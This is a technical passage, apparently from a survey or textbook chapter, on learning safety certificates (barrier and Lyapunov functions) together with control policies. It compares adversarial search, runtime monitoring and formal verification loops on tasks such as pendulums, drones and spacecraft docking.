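For coverage, they bound the worst violation in a region by the average violation on N uniform samples plus a term that shrinks like N^(−1/(m+2)), where m is the number of state variables. For an arm with ten state variables, halving that term takes 4,096 (2¹²) times as many samples. They therefore give uniform samples only a third of the weight in the certificate loss. Half goes to replay data and a sixth to states found by a gradient search for large violations.

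## Finding violations by adversarial search and by monitoring

In *adversarial search*, an optimiser looks for the states where a certificate does worst, and training then uses those states. The gradient search that supplies a sixth of Cirrincione and Fagiolini's certificate loss is a simple example. Adversarial search can reach states that no policy has visited, but it needs a model of the dynamics to predict what would happen there. *Monitoring* checks the certificate's conditions while the system runs and records the states where they fail. It needs no model, but it covers only visited states. Neither method can prove that no violations remain.

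### Training on the worst state

In 2021, Luo and Ma presented CRABS, short for "co-trained barrier certificate for safe reinforcement learning". Its certificate loss is the largest violation instead of the average one. Training looks for

min over h of max over s and s′ of −h(s′),

where s ranges over the certified set and s′ over the next states that a learned dynamics model considers possible under the policy. If the maximum is zero or less and the model is right, condition 3 holds at every certified state. One violation of size 1 among 10,000 states adds only 0.0001 to an average, but it raises the maximum to 1.

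In the braking-car example, this search could have found the flaw in h = d − v before any run went above 2 m/s. Suppose the search covers speeds up to 10 m/s, the policy brakes fully at h = 0, and a step lasts 0.1 seconds. After one step from h = 0, h is still about zero at 2 m/s but has fallen to about −0.8 at 10 m/s, so the search settles on 10 m/s.

The search doesn't need a list of irrecoverable states either. If h mistakenly certifies such a state but is negative at every unsafe state, condition 3 must fail at some certified state on the path to an unsafe state.

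Once the search finds a worst state s, the update raises h at the next state s′. If s lies on the boundary of the certified set, the update also lowers h at s, which pushes s out of the set. As with the joint hinge loss, raising h(s′) is a mistake if the system can't stay safe from s′. The car is now 9 metres from the wall at 9.8 m/s and needs 24 metres to stop, so raising h there moves the violation closer to the wall without removing it.

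### Building in two of the conditions

The violation can't move past the wall, because CRABS makes h negative at unsafe states by construction. Its formula is

h(s) = 1 − log(1 + exp(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s),

where f is a neural network, s₀ is the single initial state, and B is a hand-written function that is about 0 at safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. At s₀ the exponential equals 1, so h is 1 − log 2, or about 0.31, whatever the network's weights are. The logarithm is always positive, so h is negative wherever B exceeds 1. Conditions 1 and 2 therefore hold for any weights, and training only has to achieve condition 3.

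This closes two loopholes of the joint hinge loss. Training can't empty the certified set, because s₀ always belongs to it, and condition 3 then requires every later state of the run to belong to it too. Training also can't certify a crash. (The function B in the experiments leaves a small gap. It is 0 at the safety limit and reaches 1 only 1% beyond it, so h could be positive in that thin strip.)

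### Ten thousand candidate states

Finding the worst state is difficult because −h(s′) can have many local peaks. CRABS keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a random walk that tends uphill. Each proposed move combines a step along the gradient with random noise. The algorithm accepts or rejects the move so that, in the long run, the density of candidates at a certified state is proportional to

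exp(30 × the largest value of −h(s′)).

A candidate is then about 20 times as likely to land on a state whose violation is 0.1 larger. A heavy penalty keeps candidates inside the certified set, and gradient steps return any that end up outside.

Luo and Ma chose this method over plain gradient ascent because separate ascents often finish at the same peak, while its noise keeps the candidates spread over several peaks. They also carry the candidates over from one training step to the next, because a single step changes h only slightly and the old worst states are good starting points for the next search. The update then averages the gradient over all candidates in the certified set.

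The search can still miss a small pocket of violations. Suppose h at the next state is 0.1 across most of a four-dimensional certified set and −0.1 in a pocket that is just under 2% as wide as the set in each dimension. The pocket then takes up about a ten-millionth of the volume. Candidates are about 400 times as dense there as elsewhere, but the pocket still contains only 0.4 candidates on average and is empty about two-thirds of the time. A candidate may move into the pocket over many steps, but each move is small, and the candidate may first have to cross a wide region with no violations.

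### One round of CRABS

Each round has four stages:

1. Collect data. At each step, CRABS samples 100 noisy versions of the policy's action and takes one whose predicted next states are all certified. If there is none, it takes the policy's own action.
2. Retrain the dynamics model on all the data so far.
3. Train h against the worst states while the policy stays fixed. A small extra loss penalises h for falling below its value in the previous round, which encourages the certified set to grow.
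4. Train the policy for 2,000 steps while h stays fixed. Each step includes an update for reward and an adversarial update. For the adversarial update, CRABS searches for the worst states under the current policy and changes the policy's actions there so that h at the next state rises.

A policy could exploit a faulty certificate in the fourth stage, because the reward is changing the policy while h stays fixed. The adversarial updates counter this by testing the changing policy throughout the certified set, including at states it has never visited. If the policy brakes less at some certified state and this breaks condition 3, the search can find the violation without any runs.

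However, each stage runs for a fixed number of steps, so CRABS may start collecting data before the worst known violation is gone. Luo and Ma say they don't aim for a formal guarantee, because the search problem has misleading local optima and neural networks don't give reliable estimates of their own uncertainty.

### When the models agree on the wrong answer

The search checks the certificate against a model of the dynamics, so it is only as reliable as that model. Luo and Ma train an ensemble of five networks on the same data, treat each network's mean prediction as a possible next state, and require Condition 3 to hold for all five.

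The safety argument requires the model to be *calibrated*, which here means that the predicted set always contains the true next state. Five points can't satisfy this literally, since the true next state will almost never coincide with one of them. Luo and Ma call the five predictions a coarse approximation and say that obtaining a calibrated model is an open problem, especially away from the training data.

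If the five networks disagree about a state, at least one of them is likely to predict a next state outside the certified set. The search then finds a violation, and training tends to remove the state from the set. Such errors are harmless, and new data can correct them later. As with ensembles of safety critics, an error is dangerous when all five networks make it.

Suppose the car's brakes deliver 2 m/s² up to a speed of 2 m/s, but only 1 m/s² above it. All the data come from low speeds, and all five networks extrapolate a deceleration of 2 m/s² to higher speeds. The search finds nothing wrong with h = d − v²/4, which would be correct if the brakes delivered 2 m/s² at every speed. At 6 m/s this certificate lets the car wait until it is 9 metres from the wall before braking, but the real car needs 17 metres to stop and hits the wall at 4.2 m/s. A more thorough search wouldn't help, because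 the certificate has no violation in the model.

CRABS reduces this risk by expanding gradually. It explores close to the current policy, so the networks extrapolate only a short way in each round before new data arrive. In the example, the car might first reach 2.5 m/s and reveal the weaker brakes while it still has room to stop. This works only if the change is visible before it becomes dangerous.

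### Zero violations in four small tasks

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks, each using either a pendulum or a cart balancing a pole. Three of the tasks reward the policy for going near the safety limit.

| Task | State variables | Safety limit | Highest reward for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 2 | Pole within 86° of vertical | Keeping the pole vertical |
| Tilt | 2 | Pole within 86° of vertical | Holding the pole at 24°, the largest angle at which it can balance |
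| Move | 4 | Pole within 11°, cart within 0.9 of the centre | Moving the cart far from the centre |
| Swing | 4 | Pole within 86°, cart within 0.9 of the centre | Swinging the pole far from vertical |

CRABS had no violations during training in any of the four runs per task. The four other algorithms had many, with at least 80 unsafe episodes even on the simple pendulum and several hundred on some tasks. Those algorithms are designed to learn what is unsafe from violations, which explains part of the difference. Two of them also received 40,000 steps of earlier data, and Luo and Ma didn't count the unsafe episodes in it. CRABS earned reasonable rewards, but SAC earned the most in Move and Swing.

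Sixteen training runs without a violation are impressive for a learned certificate, but they don't rule out occasional failures. If we treat the tasks as alike, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of training runs with a violation is 17%. Luo and Ma also started training from a safe policy, which they obtained by running SAC and keeping the first safe version. The count of zero excludes any violations in that preliminary run.

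The search also takes a lot of computation. A run of Swing took about 60 hours on one graphics card, including 33 hours to train the certificate. Luo and Ma kept the tasks small mainly because an accurate dynamics model needs much more data in higher dimensions.

### What the handcrafted function shows

In another experiment, Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a fixed, hand-designed function and still trained the policy against it adversarially. The policy earned low rewards and had many violations, which might suggest that the certificate and policy need to adapt to each other.

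But the handcrafted function wasn't a barrier certificate. Luo and Ma explain that it satisfies conditions 1 and 2 but not necessarily condition 3. Its certified set may contain states from which every action leads outside, so the policy may have been unable to stay in the set. They suggest this as one reason for the violations, along with the burden that adversarial training puts on the policy.

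The experiment shows that guessing a suitable set is hard even in small systems, and that training the policy didn't make up for a bad guess. But it doesn't compare joint training with a *valid* fixed certificate, which a grid-based solver could compute for the two-dimensional pendulum. If a policy trained against that certificate also had no violations, the certificate's validity would matter more than the joint training.

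It also does not show whether training for reward leads policies to errors in CRABS certificates. Testing that would again require freezing a finished certificate and training a new policy against it, but this time without the adversarial updates.

### Two monitors for a trained pair

Without a reliable dynamics model, the simplest way to find violations is to run the system. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) starts with a policy and certificate already trained together and uses monitors to find states for retraining.

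Their *certificate monitor* flags a state if it is unsafe or if h is negative. It also flags a certified state if h falls too fast before the next observation, which means by more than 10% of its current value when observations are 0.1 seconds apart. This last check is the stricter form of condition 3 that Qin and colleagues also use.

To warn earlier, a *predictive monitor* estimates how soon the system could reach an unsafe state, leave the certified set or violate the rule on how fast h may fall. It warns when any of these times drops below a chosen threshold. The estimates assume that the system moves toward each of these events as fast as an acceleration limit allows, regardless of what the policy would do.

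To repair a policy and its certificate, Yu and colleagues run the policy from random initial states, collect the states that the monitor flags, and retrain both networks on them with the joint hinge loss. They can repeat this with the retrained networks until the monitor flags no more states. If the policy is already good enough, they retrain only the certificate.

### Repairing a drone controller

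They tested this on SABLAS, a 2022 method that trains a policy and barrier certificate together without access to the equations of the dynamics. In the main test, the policy flies a delivery drone among 1,024 other drones on fixed routes. The table gives shares of flight time, averaged over 50 new flights after each repair. The last column refers to the stricter version of the invariance condition.

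| Version | Flagged states | Safe | In certified set | Invariance condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABLAS pair before repair | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Repair from unsafe flights only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Certificate monitor | 548 | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |
| Predictive monitor, fewest flagged states | 146 | 99.06% | 100.00% | 90.11% |
| Predictive monitor, most flagged states | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% |

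The first row shows how badly a jointly trained certificate can fail. The drone was safe most of the time, but the condition that was supposed to explain its safety held less than half the time. This doesn't show that the policy exploited the certificate, since an inaccurate h would give similar numbers. Yu and colleagues also trained this policy and certificate from only 10,000 state samples, so the results may not show SABLAS at its best.

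Before repair, the drone spent about 7 seconds of each roughly 120-second flight in unsafe states. Monitoring only the policy reduced this to 4 seconds, and the certificate monitor reduced it to 1. The certificate monitor did better with fewer flagged states, probably because it can flag states earlier in a flight, when a different action can still prevent a collision. The differences between the certificate and predictive monitors are too small to rank them.

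### A certified set that contains collisions

With the certificate monitor, the drone was in the certified set for 100.00% of the time but safe for only 99.13% of it. If both figures describe the same 50 flights, h was non-negative during practically all of the 0.87% of the time when the drone was unsafe, so the repaired h violates condition 2, which requires h to be negative at unsafe states.

The pair before repair may not have had this fault. It spent 6% of the time in unsafe states and 13% outside the certified set, so all of the unsafe time could have been outside that set.

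The last two columns can improve without the certificate improving. A function that equals 1 everywhere would score 100% in both, even though it certifies every collision as safe. During retraining, only the unsafe samples directly lower h at collisions, and few of the flagged states may have been unsafe. The last two columns are therefore weak evidence of a better certificate, though the higher safety rate is good evidence that the policy improved. Measuring how often h is negative at unsafe states would also be useful.

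CRABS can't fail in this way, except in the thin strip, because its formula keeps h negative at unsafe states. The same formula might help in a monitoring method, though someone would have to write a suitable function B for hundreds of moving obstacles.

### Retraining moves the policy again

The flagged states come from the old policy's flights. After retraining, the drone may turn left to avoid a neighbour it used to hit, and then meet other drones it never came near before. The monitor has no data on those encounters until the new policy flies. Each round of retraining therefore recreates the gap between the training data and the finished controller's own runs.

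The stricter invariance condition still fails in about 9% of observations after repair, or about 110 of 1,200. Some of these failures may be old ones that retraining didn't fix, and others may be at states that only the new policy visits. Checking the repaired pair at the old flagged states would help separate the two.

Yu and colleagues also repaired a certificate while leaving the policy alone. In their second task, a ship travels on a river with 32 others. The SABLAS policy was already almost perfectly safe there, but its certificate often failed. They collected 15,000 runs for a first repair and 20,000 more for a second, and the repaired certificate had far fewer violations. Repairing only the certificate is easier because a fixed policy keeps producing the same kind of runs, so more data gradually covers what it does.

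They give no guarantee for a repaired pair and note that it could be worse than the original, though they never saw this happen. They recommend starting with a policy that is safe at least 90% of the time. With a much worse policy, a monitor would flag states nearly everywhere, and the joint hinge loss could reduce many violations by changing h instead of the policy's actions.

However, a good policy makes the remaining violations harder to find. If one run in 10,000 contains a violation, monitoring 1,000 runs will find none about 90% of the time. The loop would then stop and mark the pair as repaired.

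A newer monitor shows that the absence of alarms can be very weak evidence that a certificate is valid. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) study systems with random disturbances, where a valid h may fall in a single step but must not fall on average. Their monitor accumulates evidence from falls in h over a run and sounds an alarm when the evidence is strong enough. They prove that a valid certificate triggers an alarm in at most a set fraction of runs, such as 5%.

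In one test system, 42.88% of runs became unsafe under a jointly learned pair with an invalid certificate. Stopping each run when the monitor raised an alarm reduced this to 22.69%, and retraining the policy and certificate together reduced it to 0.04%. After retraining, the monitor raised no alarms in a million runs, although at a rate of 0.04% about 400 of them would have been unsafe. Cao and colleagues point out that neither a low alarm rate nor repeated testing and retraining can guarantee that a certificate is valid. The 0.04% rate was also measured from the same initial states as before retraining, which is a fairly easy test.

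### Later searches during joint training

Adversarial search is now common in joint training, especially for Lyapunov functions. *PolarNet* (2026) describes the usual scheme as a loop in which one program looks for counterexamples and another uses them to update the controller and certificate. Many methods search with projected gradient descent, which starts from many random states, follows the gradient towards larger violations, and moves any state that leaves the allowed region back into it. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses this search because verifiers take more computation.

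These methods also need good initialization. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) reports that joint training from random weights often fails to converge. Its method therefore first trains the controller to imitate a standard one, then trains the certificate for that controller, and finally trains both together. This is consistent with the advice to begin monitoring with a mostly safe policy.

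A hinge loss has zero gradient where the conditions hold with enough margin, so a gradient search that maximises this loss doesn't move if it starts at such a state. CRABS avoids this by maximising −h(s′) itself, which has a nonzero gradient even where there is no violation.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use a hinge loss and offer two alternatives to gradient search. One is a neural network trained to produce states with large violations. The other is a *particle swarm*, a group of candidate states that move, without using gradients, towards the worst states any of them has found so far. They also start 30% of their gradient searches close to a small region around the target state, because violations are common there. They acknowledge that these searches ensure the conditions only at individual states.

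*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often a search misses violations when the policy is fixed. Training calls a verifier only once the search stops finding violations, and it continues if the proof fails. Each call before the last therefore means that the search had missed a violation, or occasionally that the verifier was inconclusive.

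Their own method searches for whole regions of violations instead of single states. It tests random states, uses decision trees to divide the state space into boxes, and draws training states from the boxes where violations seem common. The table shows the average number of verifier calls over three training runs.

| Task | State variables | Calls with gradient search | Calls with region search |
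|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Model racing car | 4 | not certified in 150 minutes | 6.3 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 9.0 | 7.0 |

Gradient search was reliable for the pendulum but not for the robot arm, where it missed remaining violations and found none about eight times per run on average, with wide variation between runs. Clement and colleagues explain that gradient search covers only the region near its starting points, which becomes a smaller part of the space as dimensions are added. Region search did better but still needed seven calls for the robot arm.

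## Counterexamples from a formal verifier

A verifier can find violations that an adversarial search misses, as in the robot-arm task, and it can also check a policy and certificate that train together. If training continues until the verifier proves that no violations remain, that proof holds for the final policy and certificate, even if the policy repeatedly exploited errors in the certificate during training.

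### The loop

The loop repeats these steps:

1. Train the policy and certificate on a set of sampled states until the loss is zero or close to it.
2. Run a verifier to look for a state where one of the three conditions fails.
3. If the verifier returns such a state, add it to the samples and go back to step 1. If it proves that there is none, freeze the policy and certificate and stop.

Computer scientists call this *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. For the braking car with h = d − v, the verifier might return the state where the car is 6 metres from the wall and moving at 6 m/s. Even full braking violates the condition there, so training has to change h.

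*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) introduced this loop for training a policy and a neural Lyapunov function together. Gradient descent updates both to reduce the average violation of the Lyapunov conditions, and the solver dReal searches for counterexamples. Training starts from a standard linear controller because good policies were hard to learn from random parameters. Most of the learned policies were also linear, so in those cases only the certificate was a deep network.

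### How a verifier reaches its answer

A *satisfiability solver* takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. To prove that a condition holds at every state in a region, the user enters its negation, "the condition fails at some state in this region". If the solver returns *unsatisfiable*, the condition is proved.

Solvers for formulas with functions such as sine usually calculate with intervals. The solver starts with a box that contains the whole region. For each expression in the formula, it calculates a range certain to contain the expression's value everywhere in the box. If these ranges rule out a violation, it discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and tries each half. The proof is complete when no boxes remain. If the solver can't discard a box that has reached a minimum size, it reports a possible counterexample there.

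This method can fail to verify a valid certificate. For the car under full braking, h = d − v²/4 changes at the rate −v + v, where the first term comes from the shrinking distance to the wall and the second from the shrinking stopping distance. The sum is exactly zero, which satisfies the condition. But a solver that calculates the two terms separately gets a range from −1 to 1 for speeds between 5 and 6 m/s. Smaller boxes narrow the range, but it still includes negative values.

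With h = d − v²/3, the rate is −v + 4v/3, and the same calculation gives a range from 0.67 to 3, which proves the condition for the whole box at once. The certified set is smaller, however, since a car at 6 m/s now needs 12 metres instead of 9. Training therefore has to produce a valid certificate with some slack.

Networks made of ReLU neurons, which output either zero or their input, can be checked exactly. For any fixed choice of which neurons output zero, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can determine whether a violation is possible. A solver searches through these on-off patterns and rules out many at a time. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a solver of this type, Marabou. The policy has 40 hidden neurons and the certificate has 60, and the condition on successive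 states uses the certificate twice, so there are 160 on-off choices, or about 10⁴⁸ patterns. If the solver finishes, its answer is always correct, but it may take too long.

A *branch-and-bound* verifier also divides the region into pieces, but it calculates tighter bounds for networks. For each piece, it encloses every neuron's curve between two straight lines and carries these lines through the layers. The result is a pair of linear functions, one that is never above h in that piece and one that is never below it. (Training can also use such bounds directly as a loss, which is a different approach from adding counterexamples.)

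*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the gradient of h, which appears in the continuous-time condition, and combines these bounds with bounds on the dynamics. In each piece, the result either proves that the condition holds, proves that it fails somewhere, or is inconclusive. If it is inconclusive, the verifier splits the piece along its longest edge. Most splitting happens where h or the slack in its condition is close to zero.

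Vertovec and colleagues compared their verifier with dReal on identical networks. For two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, their verifier took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 11 and 30 minutes. It also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in under 2.5 minutes, where dReal timed out. But the time depends heavily on the system. A network in one benchmark needed 1,432 pieces, while a network of the same size in another needed about 3 million and took 36 minutes. Vertovec and colleagues verify finished control barrier functions and don't train any, though their counterexamples could be used in training.

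### Why errors during training don't matter

If the loop stops with a certificate h and a policy π, the verifier has proved all three conditions for that pair, and safety follows by the same induction as for any barrier certificate. The proof doesn't depend on the training data, the learning rates or the order of the updates. If an earlier policy drove at 6 m/s into a region where an earlier h was wrong, that pair failed the check and training continued.

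Co-adaptation can't produce a false certificate if the verifier is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a false condition, and the model of the dynamics is correct. Neither Qin and colleagues' statistical bound nor Ma and colleagues' convergence theorem rules out false certificates. Even with a sound verifier, co-adaptation can still waste time, keep the loop from ever stopping or leave a small certified set.

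The loop stops at the first pair that passes, so even a rare verifier error can end it with an invalid pair. Suppose a faulty verifier accepts 1% of invalid pairs, independently each time. If training submits 50 invalid pairs in a row, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. The same selection effect occurs with safety critics. A grid check with too small a safety cutoff, such as the one Jin and colleagues seem to have used, is therefore more dangerous inside a loop than after a single training run.

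dReal avoids this problem because its errors go in only one direction. It has a precision setting δ, and it may report a violation where a condition holds by a very small amount, but its answer "unsatisfiable" is always correct. Chang and colleagues point out that false reports don't affect the correctness of the final result, since they only add training states.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only a bounded region of states, so it no longer applies if a run leaves that region. Hu and colleagues explain that no algorithm can decide every formula containing functions like sine or tanh over an unbounded space.

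Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, build this limit into their definition of safety, which ignores anything that happens after the system leaves the region. This makes no difference in their test systems, because the unsafe set surrounds the allowed states and a run would have to cross it to leave the region. In other systems, someone has to check that runs can't escape the certified set through the edge of the region. Chang and colleagues ensure this by certifying only sets that lie completely inside the region.

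The region can also have a hole. Lyapunov conditions hold with very little margin near the target state, so Chang and colleagues exclude a small ball around it. For a two-link balancing robot, their formula excludes a ball of radius 0.1 from a region of radius 0.5, which is not negligible. Hu and colleagues certify the ball separately, using a linear approximation of the system. For two of their four systems, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so the proofs for those systems establish only the weaker conditions.

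A proof also applies only to the equations in the verifier's model, so errors in the model are as dangerous here as in CRABS. Hu and colleagues fit their model to recorded data and, when the data contain errors, require the conditions to hold for every model consistent with the data. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* builds an allowance for modelling error into the condition it verifies.

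Clement and colleagues give an example of how much the model can leave out. They certified a simple steering policy for a scale racing car, using a model in which the free corridor has constant width. They then tested the policy in a more realistic simulator with obstacles, sensing errors and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. On its own, the certified policy collided in four of five runs. These collisions don't contradict the proof, because the runs may have started outside the certified set or broken the model's assumptions. A controller that followed a planned path, with the certified policy as a backup and emergency braking as a last resort, had no collisions in five runs.

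Continuous-time proofs assume that the controller can react at every instant, but a real controller acts only at intervals. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2023) describes this gap as an open question.

Finally, the proof applies only to the frozen policy, which is a serious restriction for anyone who wants to keep improving performance after certification.

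Wang and colleagues get around this problem by training a control barrier function, whose condition doesn't involve a policy, and using it to filter the actions of a policy that is still learning. In a navigation task, the policy hit obstacles in several training runs without the filter and in none with it. The filtered policy ended with a lower reward because the certified set was smaller than it could have been.

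Clement and colleagues instead freeze a certificate and a backup policy. A separate task policy drives the system, and the backup policy takes over whenever the task policy's next action would take the system outside the certified set. The task policy can then change freely. Even training it for reward with this filter in place couldn't reveal an error in the certificate, because the certificate has none within the verified model. The task policy could still exploit differences between that model and the real system.

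### Why the loop may never stop

The loop must end if training always gives every stored state a slack of at least γ and the slack changes by at most L per unit of distance. Each new counterexample must then be more than γ/L away from every stored state. A bounded region has room for only finitely many states that far apart, so the verifier eventually finds no more counterexamples.

The number of counterexamples can still be very large. If the distance between two states is their largest difference along any axis, and γ/L = 0.1, a box with sides of length 2 has room for at most 441 counterexamples in two dimensions but about 86 million in six.

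Joint training can also violate both assumptions. Networks may become steeper as they fit each new counterexample, which raises L. A policy update that repairs one state can break another. Suppose the verifier finds a state where a drone has to turn left. Training teaches the drone to turn left there, but it now also turns left at a nearby state where it has to turn right, and this state becomes the next counterexample. If training concentrates on the newest counterexample, the policy may alternate between the two errors forever.

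Keeping all the old counterexamples in the loss helps, but it doesn't guarantee success. Even if some policy and certificate together satisfy the conditions at every counterexample, gradient descent may not find them, because the joint search is not convex.

With a fixed policy, the loop can be proved to end. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) uses a family of certificates for which training is a convex problem. Each counterexample permanently rules out part of this family. After finitely many rounds, the method finds a valid certificate or proves that the family doesn't contain one. *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) proves convergence for a similar loop that trains no policy. An existing controller, which need not be trustworthy, demonstrates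 what to do at each counterexample.

These proofs don't carry over to joint training. When the policy can also change, a counterexample rules out a certificate only in combination with certain policies. A certificate that failed in round 3 may be valid with the policy from round 10.

For the same reason, training has to re-evaluate stored counterexamples under the current policy. Chang and colleagues store only the state and recalculate its loss from the current policy and certificate. If they also stored the old successor state, training might distort h to fix a problem the policy no longer has.

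Re-evaluation also saves time. Checking a few thousand stored states is almost instant, and if the new pair fails at any of them, the verifier doesn't need to run.

False reports from the verifier can stall the loop, though they can't lead to a false proof. Wang and colleagues' verifier stops splitting a box at a minimum size and adds its centre to the data as a counterexample, even if the condition holds there. If it does hold and the loss has no margin, that state contributes nothing to the loss. Unless other states still produce a gradient, training leaves the network unchanged and the verifier reports the same box again. Their loss includes a small margin, which makes this less likely. They state that their training isn't guaranteed to converge, and they stop it after 100 rounds.

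Zhao and colleagues train a policy network and a barrier network together on a grid of states until the loss is zero, then run the solver iSAT3. If the proof fails, they raise the margins in the hinge loss and train again, without adding counterexamples. For a car that has to follow a straight path, the first pair of networks, trained with no margin, failed. The proof succeeded after they raised the margin on the invariance condition to 0.01. The larger margin leaves slack to absorb the solver's approximation errors, but it can't help if the proof fails because of a violation far from any grid point.

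Mandal and colleagues also add several states near each counterexample, so that the networks learn to behave well in a neighbourhood instead of fitting a single point. To avoid overfitting to the counterexamples, they cut the learning rate from 0.005 in the first round to 0.0001 for retraining. Smaller updates should also make it less likely that repairing one state breaks others.

In most of these methods, it is hard to tell what caused a timeout. There may be no valid pair, the networks may be too small to represent one, the verifier may be too imprecise, or training may have needed one more round.

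### Updating one network or both

Changing only the certificate keeps the policy's actions fixed, so a new action can't bring back an earlier violation. The drawback is that no certificate can make an unsafe policy safe. If the car brakes too weakly to stop from some initial state, the loop will keep producing counterexamples until someone changes the policy.

If only the policy changes, conditions 1 and 2 don't need to be rechecked, because they don't involve the policy. Each counterexample to condition 3 is then a state where the policy needs a better action. If h is a control barrier function, such an action exists at every certified state, so every counterexample can in principle be repaired without changing h. If h isn't one, the loop may get stuck at a state where no action works, as probably happened with the handcrafted function in the CRABS experiments.

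Updating both the certificate and the policy can escape either dead end, but the convergence proofs no longer apply. None of the studies described here tests all three options on the same system. A sensible compromise is to change the certificate first and the policy only if that fails, as Lv and colleagues do for repairs.

The software tool *Fossil* is an intermediate case. Its first version found certificates for systems without a learned policy. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) added policies that train in the same loop as the certificate, with a choice of three satisfiability solvers. But the policy's loss does not depend on the certificate. It rewards actions that move the system towards a central target state, and the certificate then has to fit whatever policy results.

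This removes one direction of co-adaptation, since errors in the certificate don't affect that loss. But the loss also leaves out the unsafe set, so if the direct route to the target leads through an obstacle, a policy trained on this loss alone isn't penalized for taking it.

### Run times and success rates

The table compares the main loops. The times come from different computers and tasks, so only large differences mean much.

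| Study | What the loop trains | State variables | Typical time to a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Policy and Lyapunov function | 2 to 6 | 26 seconds to 1.8 hours |
| Zhao and colleagues | Policy and barrier certificate | 2 to 3 | 35 seconds to 1.9 hours |
| Wang and colleagues | Control barrier function, no policy | 2 | 20 minutes |
| Mandal and colleagues | Policy and combined certificate | 4 | 1.9 hours for a small starting region |
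| Clement and colleagues | Certificate for a fixed policy | 2 to 6 | 2 to 33 minutes |

Training took most of the time in Chang and colleagues' experiments. For the two-link robot, training took 100 minutes and the search for counterexamples took 8 minutes.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, verification became the bottleneck when the number of state variables rose from two to three. All the policies had 5 hidden neurons and all the certificates had 10. The final check took between 5 and 15 seconds with two state variables. With three, it took 22 minutes for a bicycle and 1.7 hours for an artificial test system.

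Wang and colleagues show how much a faster verifier can help. For a pendulum and a certificate with 36 hidden neurons, their branch-and-bound loop reached a proof in 20 minutes. The same loop with a satisfiability solver ran for 1.5 hours and hit the limit of 100 rounds without a proof. The solver took 1.3 seconds per counterexample and found only a few per round, while branch and bound took 0.004 seconds per counterexample and returned every box it couldn't resolve.

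An existing training method without a verifier took only 10 minutes on this task, and its function violated the condition at 13 of a million test points (0.0013%). A loop with a verifier would have continued training despite so few violations.

Mandal and colleagues ran the most informative experiments on joint training, because they repeated each one five times and reported the failures. In their task, a spacecraft must dock with another while obeying a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. The certificate must prove that the spacecraft docks and never enters an unsafe state. Mandal and colleagues first trained the policy by reinforcement learning, then trained the policy and certificate together in the loop, with a limit of 12 hours.

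The loop never produced a false proof, but with an ordinary certificate network it produced a proof in only one of 25 attempts, for the smallest of five starting regions. A second version fixed the certificate's value at all goal and unsafe states by construction, much as CRABS does for unsafe states. It succeeded in all five attempts when the spacecraft started within 2 metres of the target along each axis, taking 3 to 10 rounds. Within 3 metres it succeeded in two of five attempts, and within 4 or 5 metres in none.

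For larger regions, they train a chain of pairs. The first pair brings the spacecraft to the dock from nearby. Once this pair passes verification, they freeze it and train a second pair that only has to bring the spacecraft into the region certified by the first, and so on. Later training can't undo an earlier proof because it doesn't change the earlier networks.

With five pairs, Mandal and colleagues covered starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis, and all five attempts at the last stage succeeded. This took 5.7 hours in total, counting only the fastest attempt at each stage. Someone still has to choose the intermediate regions, and they leave a general method for this to future work.

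*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* also avoids verifying a whole many-agent system at once. It trains and verifies policies and certificates for a small group of agents, then transfers them to larger groups with the same local structure.

Better counterexamples can also shorten the loop. Training on a single counterexample can repair one state while its neighbours still fail, so Clement and colleagues search for whole regions of counterexamples. The next table compares their method with gradient search on the time to a proof and the resulting certificates. The certified share is the percentage of safe states that are in the certified set, where a state counts as safe if the fixed policy stayed safe from it for 100 simulated steps.

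| Task | State variables | Time, gradient search | Time, region search | Certified share, gradient search | Certified share, region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 min | 2 min | 97% | 97% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 97 min | 21 min | 94% | 95% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 139 min | 33 min | 46% | 45% |
| Model racing car | 4 | no proof in 150 min | 29 min | – | 62% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 133 min | 29 min | 49% | 70% |

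Gradient-search times varied widely between training runs, but region search was faster on every task. Region search didn't enlarge the certified set for the cart-pole, where the violations have curved boundaries that the method's rectangular boxes fit poorly.

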